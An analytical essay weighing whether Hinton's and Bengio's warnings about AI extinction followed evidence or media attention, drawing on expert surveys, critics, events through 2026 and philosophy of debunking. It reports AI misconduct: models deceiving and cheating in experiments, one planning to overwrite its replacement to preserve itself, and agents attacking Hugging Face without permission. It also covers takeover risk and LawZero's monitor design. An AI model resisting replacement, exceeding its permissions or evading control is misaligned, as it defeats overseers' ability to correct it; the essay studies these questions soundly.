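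Wording affects the risk estimates too. In the 2023 survey, the mean was 16.2 per cent on the general question but 9 per cent on the outcomes question, even though the outcomes question assumes that the most dangerous kind of AI has already arrived. Part of the gap may arise because only the general question mentions disempowerment. People may also give lower answers when they have to assign probabilities to four other outcomes. The gap between the two questions is several times larger than the change in either the median or the mean on the general question from 2022 to 2023.

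When people answer in round numbers, a few changed answers can also move the median sharply. Suppose that, of 100 researchers answering the general question, 40 say less than 5 per cent, 12 say exactly 5, and 48 say 10 or more. The median is 5. If three of the 12 now say 10 instead, the median doubles to 10, although the other 97 answers have not changed. The real figures were close to the point where this could happen. In 2022, according to Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created*, 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while a quarter put the chance at zero. Answers could therefore have shifted a good deal on either side of 5 per cent while the median stayed the same.

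The mean is sensitive to such movement, but a few very worried people can sway it. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 64 per cent, their mean is 16. If the last researcher lowers their answer to 29, the mean falls to 9 and the median stays at 5. The drop on the outcomes question might have a similar cause, with fewer very high answers and little change in the middle.

Most of the people AI Impacts contacts don't reply, and those who do may not be representative. About a fifth replied in 2016 and 15 per cent in 2023. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) was sceptical of the 2023 rate because researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. An interested audience can give very different answers. On nearly the same question, the median estimate of Soares's Harvard audience was ten times the researchers', even before he spoke.

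In the journal version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this problem and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about those groups, but they could not find out how worried the non-respondents were. Selection may also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

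A bias that stays the same in every round would distort the level of concern but not the trend. The bias could hide a media effect only if it changed in 2023 by enough to cancel that effect. This is possible, since researchers tired of reading about extinction might have been keener than before to answer the survey and record their doubts, but they might equally have ignored it.

The surveys are of limited use in explaining the turns, mainly because Hinton and Bengio were not typical researchers. Journalists telephoned them, governments invited them to speak and their friends ran the leading laboratories. The publicity could have influenced them strongly without affecting the average conference author. They had also thought about the new systems for longer than a respondent could while answering a survey. And the surveys can't reveal a small number of large changes of mind. If 20 of the 1,321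 people who answered the general question in 2023 had raised their estimates from 5 to 50 per cent since the previous year, the mean would have risen by about 0.7 percentage points and the median would probably not have changed.

### The rise by December 2024

In the December 2024 round, the median on the general question was 10 per cent. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania, gives the same figure. This was double the earlier median, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, so the median had only just reached 10. Most of the increase in the median may come from a few people in the middle of the range moving from one round number to the next.

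The sample changed as well. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. If the researchers who had stopped replying were the unworried ones, the average would have risen without anyone becoming more worried. The invitations went to people who had published in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and some of them may have been new to the field. AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds people to invite.

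A change in wording is a less likely cause, because the general question was already the same in substance and AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical between rounds so that it can compare the results.

If the rise is real, neither explanation fits it neatly. The forecast date for HLMI moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and an earlier arrival might make catastrophe more likely by leaving less time for safety research. But then the much larger shift of 13 years should have raised the risk estimates in 2023, and it didn't. Media attention doesn't easily explain the delay either, because researchers had time to react to the headlines of May 2023 before the survey that October.

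Causes that act slowly fit the delay better. Bengio took months to change his view, and researchers who first encountered the arguments in 2023 might well have needed longer. Gates's interviews suggest that hearing the arguments can have a lasting effect. Worry about extinction had also become more respectable, so it would have been easier for a young researcher to hear the arguments from someone she admired. Learning and social influence would both work gradually, and survey averages can't separate their effects.

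Two events in the autumn of 2024 could also have contributed. In September OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. This was progress on the deliberate reasoning that Bengio had thought was missing. In October Hinton won his Nobel Prize. The release of o1 would fit a rational explanation and the prize would fit a sociological one, but AI Impacts surveyed people in December, after both events, so the survey's timing can't separate their effects.

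Researchers also continued to disagree more than the averages suggest. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents in December 2024 put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". Many researchers may not realise how far apart they are. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10 per cent answered "a lot".

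### What the critics said about the survey

Some researchers think the survey encourages the fears it is meant to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take it after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were asked from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume HLMI will exist, since not every researcher accepts that it will. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

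Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying the mechanism, the AI's capabilities or the time frame. He argued that such vague ideas are dangerous because people use them to divert attention from "mundane but much more urgent issues".

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. She did not think this had to displace other subjects. Some critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people supposed.

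Dietterich is right that assuming HLMI could make the results sound more alarming than they are. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 10 per cent chance of ever existing, and would then have a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, puts the overall risk at 1 per cent but has to answer 10. The general question avoids this problem, and its median in 2023 was the same. AI Impacts' *FAQ* similarly points out that, of four differently worded questions about extinction or something like it, three had medians of 5 per cent that year and one had 10. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on one badly phrased question, but weaker evidence that 5 per cent was a considered estimate, because a person might also write 5 per cent if she thought something unlikely and didn't want to rule it out.

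The question with the median of 10 per cent did name a cause, people's inability to control future AI systems. Extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet the people asked about it gave a higher median answer. Describing the danger more specifically, as van Erven wanted, may therefore raise researchers' estimates without making those estimates more careful.

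These objections weaken the 5 per cent figure more than the comparison between 2022 and 2023, because any fear the questions caused would have been present in both years. The survey can also produce unalarming results, since the mean on the outcomes question fell. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions aren't a reliable guide to the truth.

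Van Erven's concern about priorities is harder to answer with a survey of probabilities, because researchers can believe that extinction is possible and still worry more about something else. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 83 per cent of those surveyed thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. They were also divided over the pace of AI development. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a slower one and 34 per cent a faster one, although the share who wanted it much slower had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked for their main concern in their own words.

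## Whether the concern followed the evidence or the attention after 2023

Hinton and Bengio's fear of AI should have weakened along with the publicity if publicity caused it. If evidence caused it, their fear should have lasted while the evidence held up, and risen or fallen with new findings. The times when they became less worried are especially informative, because someone who only ever finds reasons for more alarm may not be following the evidence.

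Staying worried is weak evidence by itself, because people tend to stick to views they have stated in public. Suppose that a researcher who turned to AI risk for good reasons has a 90 per cent chance of still being worried two years later, while one who merely caught the excitement, and told nobody, has a 20 per cent chance. If he is still worried, that is 4.5 times as probable on the first account as on the second. But if he caught the excitement and then signed letters, testified to legislators and became famous for his warnings, he might have an 80 per cent chance of still being worried. The ratio falls to 9 to 8, and his persistence tells us almost nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

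Hinton and Bengio had committed themselves very publicly, so their later statements are most useful where the two men changed their positions and explained why.

### Whether attention faded

No one seems to have published a count of how much the press wrote about extinction from AI between 2024 and early 2026. Techdirt's *2024* (2024) reports that "AI panic" peaked and then fell, but this is a hostile critic's impression. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage of AI's dangers, finds existential risk in 6.7 per cent of its North American articles and 9 per cent of those from Europe and the Middle East, the highest share in the study. Extinction was evidently a minor theme, but we can't tell from a single set of percentages whether it was becoming more or less common.

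The change in politics is easier to see. Governments met in Britain in November 2023 for the AI Safety Summit, but France called the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In September 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill, supported by Hinton and Bengio, that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. According to Fortune, researchers had talked about an AI apocalypse for years, but the subject was largely absent from the US Senate floor until 2026.

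In April 2025, Bengio told an audience that when he shared his concerns, people seemed to think, "Another day, another apocalyptic prediction."

So political attention to the risk of extinction probably fell between late 2023 and early 2025, and press attention may have too. But AI itself stayed in the news, so anyone frightened by its constant presence would have had little relief. Hinton and Bengio also remained in demand, Hinton as a Nobel laureate and Bengio as the head of an international study.

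AI Impacts' respondents are better subjects for this test, because they answered privately and had no public position to defend. If publicity had been keeping their estimates of the risk high, those estimates should have fallen as publicity faded. Instead, the median estimate rose from 5 to 10 per cent between October 2023 and December 2024. This is only weak evidence against the attention explanation, because different people answered each time and the Paris summit was still two months away.

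### Bengio's new reasons

In an interview from the autumn of 2023, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio confirmed his estimate of 5 to 20 years for human-level AI. He also guessed, laughing, that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from 0.1 per cent to perhaps 5 per cent. This suggests he didn't see himself as joining a majority. He thought most of his colleagues were still uncomfortable with the question.

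By April 2025, Bengio had evidence that hadn't existed when he signed the extinction statement. In his TED talk (*Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio, 2025), he cited a study showing that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling every seven months, which comes to an almost 400-fold increase over five years. He also described recent experiments in which advanced models deceived people, cheated or tried to preserve themselves. In one, a model read that a new version would replace it and planned in its written reasoning to overwrite the new version with its own code and weights.

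The experiments on deception bear on whether people could control human-level AI, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 had mainly changed Bengio's mind in 2023 about how soon it would arrive. A model that plans to avoid replacement is some evidence about control, but not strong evidence, because researchers design such situations to find out whether a model will misbehave. Bengio was also well placed to hear about every alarming result and may have heard less about the dull ones. But he did mention that AI was still weak at planning, which was a reason for less concern because he thought this weakness was the main thing separating AI from human-level thinking.

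In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that people can trust to be honest. Ten months later he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he spent all his working time on LawZero, except for his policy work. By then it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Bengio hoped to raise hundreds of millions with help from governments, but competing with the largest companies would take billions.

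LawZero's design, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, would learn to assign probabilities to claims. A language model instead learns to imitate what people write, including false claims such as that the Earth is flat. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which can teach it to please them instead of telling the truth. Scientist AI's training data would distinguish facts that people can check, such as mathematical proofs and measurements, from reports of what somebody said. The model would have to explain why people say the Earth is flat, and the best explanation would usually be that they are mistaken.

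Such a model would have no goals, just as a weather model predicts rain without trying to cause or prevent it. Developers could use it to monitor other AI systems by having it estimate how likely a proposed action was to cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability was too high. Bengio later extended the design to systems that act by having the model estimate which actions would achieve a user's goal safely.

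Working on this design made him more optimistic. He told Wiblin that about eight months of mathematical work had turned his intuitions into precise conditions under which an AI would be extremely unlikely to do serious harm of its own accord. He now saw a way to avoid unintended loss of control, which he thought was probably less likely than a small group of people using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship.

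Bengio's announcement that the danger he was famous for warning about might have a solution is the best evidence in either man's later record that he was responding to reasons. Public commitment alone would hardly have led him to say this, and he explained what had changed his mind and when. However, he came up with the proposed solution himself, and he told Wiblin that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, so outsiders couldn't check whether it justified his optimism. He also heads a project that needs hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives him an interest in believing that it will work. Wiblin reports that critics object that the approach might be less sound in practice and might arrive too late to matter.

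Even if Bengio is right about the mathematics, his overall estimate of the danger need not have fallen much. In his FAQ's formula, the new method would reduce P<sub>C</sub>, the chance that somebody accidentally makes a dangerously misaligned AI, but not P<sub>B</sub>, the chance that somebody deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic goal. If both were 30 per cent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent. If the method cut P<sub>C</sub> to 10 per cent, the total would still be 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 per cent. And P<sub>C</sub> would fall only if the leading companies adopted the method, which they had not done.

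Bengio had worried about the concentration of power before he worried about loss of control, so he was giving more weight to an old fear. He also had a reason to think that loss of control was less pressing. Both points count against the sceptical objection that he had replaced one catastrophe with another and stayed as alarmed as before.

His conduct is harder to interpret than his stated views. He told Wiblin that even a 1 per cent chance of something going terribly wrong was unacceptable to him. Someone with that threshold would keep working on AI safety whether he put the risk at 2 per cent or 50, so his continued work is little evidence of whether new findings have moved him. He also said that deciding to act on the danger had saved him from his anxiety. That is an understandable reason to continue, and it would hold whatever the size of the danger.

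### Hinton's estimates

In December 2024 Hinton estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). His May 2023 figure of 50 per cent had no deadline and expressed only his ignorance, so the two figures do not show a large fall in his estimate. He was not obviously less worried, since he was supporting safety laws and warning people as often as before.

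Hinton was more hopeful in August 2025, when he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would care about people even after surpassing them in intelligence. In 2015 and 2023 he had cited a baby controlling its mother as the only exception to the rule that less intelligent beings don't control more intelligent ones, and he now proposed it as a model for AI.

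Hinton needed no new AI system or experiment to have this thought, and he didn't know how to build such instincts into a machine. He had changed his mind in a similar way in early 2023, by connecting things he already knew. This makes his views hard to predict from the evidence available at the time, and the same process that made him more hopeful could also make him more fearful.

By November 2026 Hinton sounded gloomier. He expected AI to cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems, according to *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) in The Guardian. He said that he was not a doomer and that AI could still bring a wonderful future, but also that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it", according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He also had a policy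 to promote, which he had lacked in 2023. He wanted an independent authority, like the US drug regulator, to demand statistical evidence that an AI model does more good than harm before a company releases it.

Hinton's public role may help to keep him worried. In a documentary about AI, he said that his reputation made him a spokesman and that he felt a duty to use it fully for this cause (Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*). A spokesman has more to lose by changing his mind than a private person does. But the prediction he gave Booth could be a test of whether he is following the evidence. If no such incident occurs by the end of 2027, he should become at least a little less worried.

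### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission during a test of their abilities. Hinton compared this and similar incidents to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned of human extinction in a widely read post. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that several leading researchers agreed with Coxon.

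One of these researchers, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots usable. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests. On 9 September he joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), leaders in AI were warning at the time that progress was outpacing safety.

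Coxon's warning and the attack on Hugging Face make 2026 look like a repeat of 2023, because evidence and attention again arrived together. The two are even harder to separate by timing in 2026, because the attack provided evidence about how AI agents behave and was also a news story that anyone could understand.

The public was more receptive to Coxon's warning than to Hinton's. Fortune points out that when Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no public backlash against AI to help his warning spread, whereas by 2026 many Americans were angry about data centres. This helps explain why Coxon's warning reached so many people, but it doesn't explain why he believed it.

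Christiano's case is a better test than those of 2023, because salience can hardly explain his alarm. He had been thinking about the danger for years, and had written an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016. Unlike Bengio, who turned to AI risk in 2023, Christiano was already worried when he became more so in 2026, and he gave numbers and reasons.

Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) subjectively puts the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He argues that companies might soon automate AI research and each improvement would then help to produce the next, perhaps leading quickly to AI far more capable than people. He also argues that training AI agents to get as much reward as they can could motivate them to undermine human control and cover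 their tracks. Researchers have long thought this possible in theory, and he thinks recent incidents have made it more than theoretical.

Two months later he was more alarmed. On 9 November he opened a series of three lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*). He said the risk would be "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high.

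His reasons had changed in the meantime. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two-thirds. He cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems now did about 40 per cent of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also said that AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, which he called an alarming "warning shot". He said AI could start to improve itself very quickly if the same happened in machine learning, which resembles mathematics in some ways, but he granted that machine learning is messier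 and depends more on scarce computing power.

A rough calculation suggests that these reasons could justify only a modest increase in the estimated risk. If all of the 15 per cent risk depended on sustained acceleration, and nothing else changed, raising the chance of acceleration from one-half to two-thirds would raise the risk to 20 per cent (15 × ⅔ ÷ ½). A one-in-five chance of losing control of the world is certainly high. But Christiano's language had become much more dramatic, and his argument perhaps supported only this increase.

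Reporters made the concern sound even more dramatic. Wells's subheading has Christiano saying that AI "will probably kill most of us", but Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die. The most likely cause of death can still be less likely than not, as with heart disease, which is the most common cause worldwide but accounts for a minority of deaths.

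Christiano's institutional position gave him reasons both to play down the dangers of AI and to stress them. In replies to his September statement on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that he had softened his writing even further, while another thought the post was stark compared with his earlier writing. A third said that joining OpenAI's board would stop him from discussing the AI companies honestly. A director has reason not to embarrass the organisation he helps to run, so his seat probably didn't make him exaggerate. But he gave his November lectures to an audience that had come to hear about the dangers of AI, and Infobae cites Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps some safety organisations to raise money. Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to treat that as the whole explanation. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) invites readers to support the lectures,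 but this is normal for a charity and isn't evidence of the speaker's reasons.

The most useful evidence for separating the two explanations would come from people who knew the facts but hadn't seen the news coverage. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and had reached a similar conclusion to his. They could not publish their results. If he described their work accurately, it supports the rational explanation, because these researchers had evidence that the press didn't. But they had also read the news that summer, and outsiders can't check their findings.

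### Company heads

The executives are the hardest case because they had access to the best evidence, received the most attention and had the most money at stake. In September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Altman and Musk backed him. Amodei kept warning about AI after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November (Kennedy 2026, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

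Someone who tells investors that his product may destroy humanity is only partly speaking against his own interest. Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue them if they don't, so for Anthropic a warning was protection as well as an admission. It evidently didn't put buyers off, since Channel 4 News reported that the offering valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

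AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues more harshly that AI executives talk about existential risk as a strategy. It contrasts them with American tobacco executives in the 1950s, who answered evidence about the dangers of smoking by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. This argument may explain why some AI executives find such talk convenient, but not why Christiano or Coxon would join in, or why executives became more vocal in the months after the incidents. The incidents gave executives new reason both to be concerned and to look responsible.

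Kennedy reports that Hinton was glad Anthropic was warning people. But Hinton told The Guardian that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, understood the risks and would "rather have the money". He was explaining their behaviour by their incentives without disputing their beliefs, a distinction that critics of his own warnings have not always made.

### From Toronto to Dublin

Hinton hosted Christiano's lectures, and his response shows one researcher's judgement influencing another's. Hinton had previously said that AI might surpass human intelligence within ten years. According to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), he found it alarming that Christiano expected the danger so much sooner. On 11 November he said he had been hearing at "Paul's" lectures that a takeover could happen in the next 18 months, which he called terrifying. He added that he would tell a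 group of government leaders about this on Friday and see how they reacted.

That Friday Hinton spoke to the leaders of the European Union's 27 countries in Dublin, at their first summit on AI. Christiano was the only source for the 18-month figure, at least, but a leader who had read about his lectures and then heard Hinton might have thought that two eminent scientists had independently reached the same conclusion. An informational cascade could start this way, although Hinton had heard Christiano's arguments as well as his conclusion, and could judge them for himself.

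The leaders had plenty of other advice. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, urged them to invest more. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) presents the meeting as a debate about both. Afterwards Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for faster adoption of AI and said Europe's technological independence would require at least €500 billion of investment.

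## What each explanation implies about whether to believe them

Hinton and Bengio could be right about AI whatever made them worried. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Later experiments confirmed that the molecule is a ring, even though a dream is poor evidence for it. Rejecting the idea because of the dream would have been an example of the genetic fallacy, which is to infer that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it. People commit the same fallacy when they say that Hinton must be wrong because he enjoys attention, or that LeCun must be wrong because Meta paid him.

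The origin of a belief does matter, however, when we rely on somebody's word. Most people can't judge how close neural networks are to human intelligence, so they treat Hinton's opinion as evidence. Suppose a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees. The room may be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no reason to think so, because it would be the same at any temperature. Likewise, if Hinton would have become worried whether or not AI was dangerous, his worry is no evidence of danger. This debunking argument removes a reason to believe in the danger without giving a reason to disbelieve in it.

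### When a cause discredits a belief

Every belief has causes, and many of those causes are good reasons to hold it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This memory both causes and justifies the belief. Similarly, PaLM's explanation of a joke could have both caused Hinton's alarm and been a good reason for it.

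The troubling causes of a belief are those that have no bearing on whether it is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) is about such causes, and its main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on facts about the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

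Ronald Dworkin would have told Cohen not to worry. If Cohen had good reasons for his view, he was lucky that Oxford had led him to it. Vavova answers that this reasoning would let people ignore almost any evidence of their own mistakes. A woman who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it, however sure she feels.

Other philosophers think that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. If so, it might not matter that Cohen would have reached a different conclusion at Harvard. But he could still have broken his own standards of reasoning, for example through wishful thinking. Learning about an irrelevant influence on his belief could give him reason to suspect that he had.

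White thinks Cohen should worry because able people at Harvard rejected the distinction, and that how Cohen came to accept it gives him no further reason to worry. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would have good reason to doubt their beliefs.

White also warns that debunking can go too far, because if we had to doubt every belief whose reliability we couldn't establish independently, we would have to doubt nearly everything. Vavova therefore proposes a narrower rule, that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason can't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

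She illustrates the rule with an imaginary experiment. People read some data about pet therapy and become convinced that it helps chronically ill patients. The experimenters then tell them that hidden images had primed half of them to interpret the data this way. Each participant has a 50 per cent chance of having been primed, and should be less confident. Somebody could also have secretly primed the experimenters, but they have no evidence of this and needn't worry about it. By this standard, critics of Hinton and Bengio need evidence that something probably misled the two men, not just that something could have.

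### What a social explanation has to establish

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when we may discount another person's opinion because of bias. In one example, a father at a school music contest says that his son Aksel played better than Kirsten. Parents seldom judge their own children impartially, so we can reasonably discount his opinion. But if he is a professional contest judge trained to avoid this kind of favouritism, we can't dismiss his opinion just because he is Aksel's father. To discount someone's opinion for bias, we need a reason to think that a biasing influence affects them and no reason to think that something else cancels it out.

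A desire for status would undermine Hinton's warning only if it would have led him to give the same warning without the evidence. That seems unlikely, since he was already famous around 2016 and wasn't worried then.

The excitement over ChatGPT is a better candidate, because it was new that winter. But people were excited partly because ChatGPT worked much better than earlier chatbots, so the concern of a researcher who merely caught the excitement would still be weak evidence that machines were becoming more capable. It would be even weaker evidence that people couldn't control them, since most of the excitement was about what ChatGPT could do.

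An explanation of why someone spoke publicly doesn't undermine what he said. Leaving Google made it easier for Hinton to give interviews in May, but it didn't affect whether he had good reasons for the conclusion he reached in February. If a factory worker reports a gas leak only after finding another job, he may have delayed for selfish reasons, but the leak is no less likely to be real. Researchers who had hidden their fears for years would be more credible than newcomers in one respect, because the publicity of 2023 can't have caused those fears.

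Bengio's case is less clear. His estimate of when human-level AI would arrive moved further than two chatbots could easily justify, which is some reason to think that excitement made him overreact, though we can't tell by how much. Yarandi argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that when an influence on a belief is worrying but not damning, the person has a reason to investigate further but doesn't have to drop the belief. Bengio did investigate further, by turning to the literature on AI safety.

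### Two turns in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much these distinctions matter. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 19) that the danger is real, meaning that AI will cause a catastrophe unless people take much stronger precautions. She also thinks an eminent researcher is three times as likely to turn to AI risk if the danger is real (60 per cent) as if it isn't (20 per cent). If two such researchers turn to AI risk, how far she should change her estimate depends on what she thinks caused them to.

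| What she assumes about the two turns | Combined likelihood ratio | Her new credence |
|---|---|---|
| They were independent | 3 × 3 = 9 | 32% |
| The second merely copied the first | 3 × 1 = 3 | 14% |
| Social causes would have produced both anyway | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5% |

In the first case, her odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of about 32 per cent. In the last case, she returns to 5 per cent and goes no lower, because a debunked warning isn't evidence of safety.

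In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert is equally likely to follow the first whether the first is right or wrong. This holds even if the second expert follows the first only 40 per cent of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases.

The reader will seldom be certain whether social causes would have produced a turn anyway. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they would have in Hinton's case. His chance of turning is then 80 per cent if the danger is real (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 60 per cent if it isn't (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2). The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33, and his turn raises her credence from 5 per cent to only 6.6 per cent, instead of 14 per cent without that suspicion. So a debunking argument can greatly weaken the evidence even if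 it has only an even chance of being right. But 50 per cent seems too high for Hinton, since he didn't turn after the warnings of 2014–16, and LeCun lived through the same excitement in 2023 without turning.

The reader should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she has already become more worried after using GPT-4, she shouldn't give Hinton's opinion full weight, because it is partly based on similar systems. His opinion should move her further only to the extent that he knows or understands things she doesn't.

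### How independent Hinton and Bengio were

There is good evidence that Bengio's turn was at least partly independent of Hinton's. He signed the pause letter before Hinton's resignation became public, he says the two reached their conclusions separately, and they gave different reasons.

Some of Bengio's later agreement is less independent. He already knew Hinton's views when he told the Associated Press, two days after the news of Hinton's resignation, that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don’t agree on solutions*. Later that month he adopted Hinton's argument about digital minds. Goldman would still give this agreement some weight if Bengio examined the argument critically and would have rejected a bad one. *When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that even uncritical agreement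 can sometimes be worth something. It might be, for example, if a follower is good at choosing whom to follow. Bengio is better placed than most people to judge Hinton's reliability.

A more serious problem is that the two men could have made the same mistake without influencing each other that spring. Time describes Hinton as Bengio's mentor, and both had spent decades defending neural networks, which could have led them both to overestimate what such networks could do. They were also judging similar systems. A second expert may notice something the first missed, but the same features of those systems could mislead both.

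Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, didn't share Hinton's enthusiasm for neural networks. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, Marcus wrote that the two were "not known for getting along", and they still disagreed about technical details after Hinton resigned. Yet Marcus wrote that they now agreed that AI posed serious risks in both the short and the long term. He is unlikely to have said so out of deference to Hinton. But if their accounts of how AI would cause harm conflict, at least one of them is wrong, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

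In the example, the reader should therefore give Bengio's turn a ratio between 1, the value for a copy, and 3, the value for a fully independent judgement. If she chooses 2, the two turns together raise her credence to 24 per cent (odds of 6 to 19).

### What their expertise covers

Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a domain and can use them to answer new questions in it. Hinton and Bengio are experts on how neural networks learn. This expertise helps them judge what AI systems can do and what might improve them. It helps them less in predicting how governments will respond, whether criminals will misuse AI, or whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

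Even on timing, their record is mixed. Both say they used to think human-level AI was much further off than they do now, so either their old estimates or their new ones are badly wrong. But they were right about the promise of neural networks when most of their colleagues doubted it. A 2023 profile in the New Statesman suggests that those years taught Hinton to trust his intuition. When the interviewer objected that he was attributing motives to AI models without knowing they had any, Hinton agreed that the motives of existing models are unknown but still expected AI to seek more control to achieve the goals people set. "My intuition is: we're toast," he said. He developed his intuition on networks he could build and test, but nobody has yet been able to test what a superhuman machine would do.

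Bengio acknowledges this difficulty. He writes that AI researchers are used to running controlled experiments, but nobody has experience of machines more intellectually capable than people. To think about the danger, researchers have to reason more like social scientists, which makes their conclusions less certain. Bengio had worked on AI governance for several years, so he had more relevant experience than most computer scientists, but he did not have the expertise in social change that he had in neural networks.

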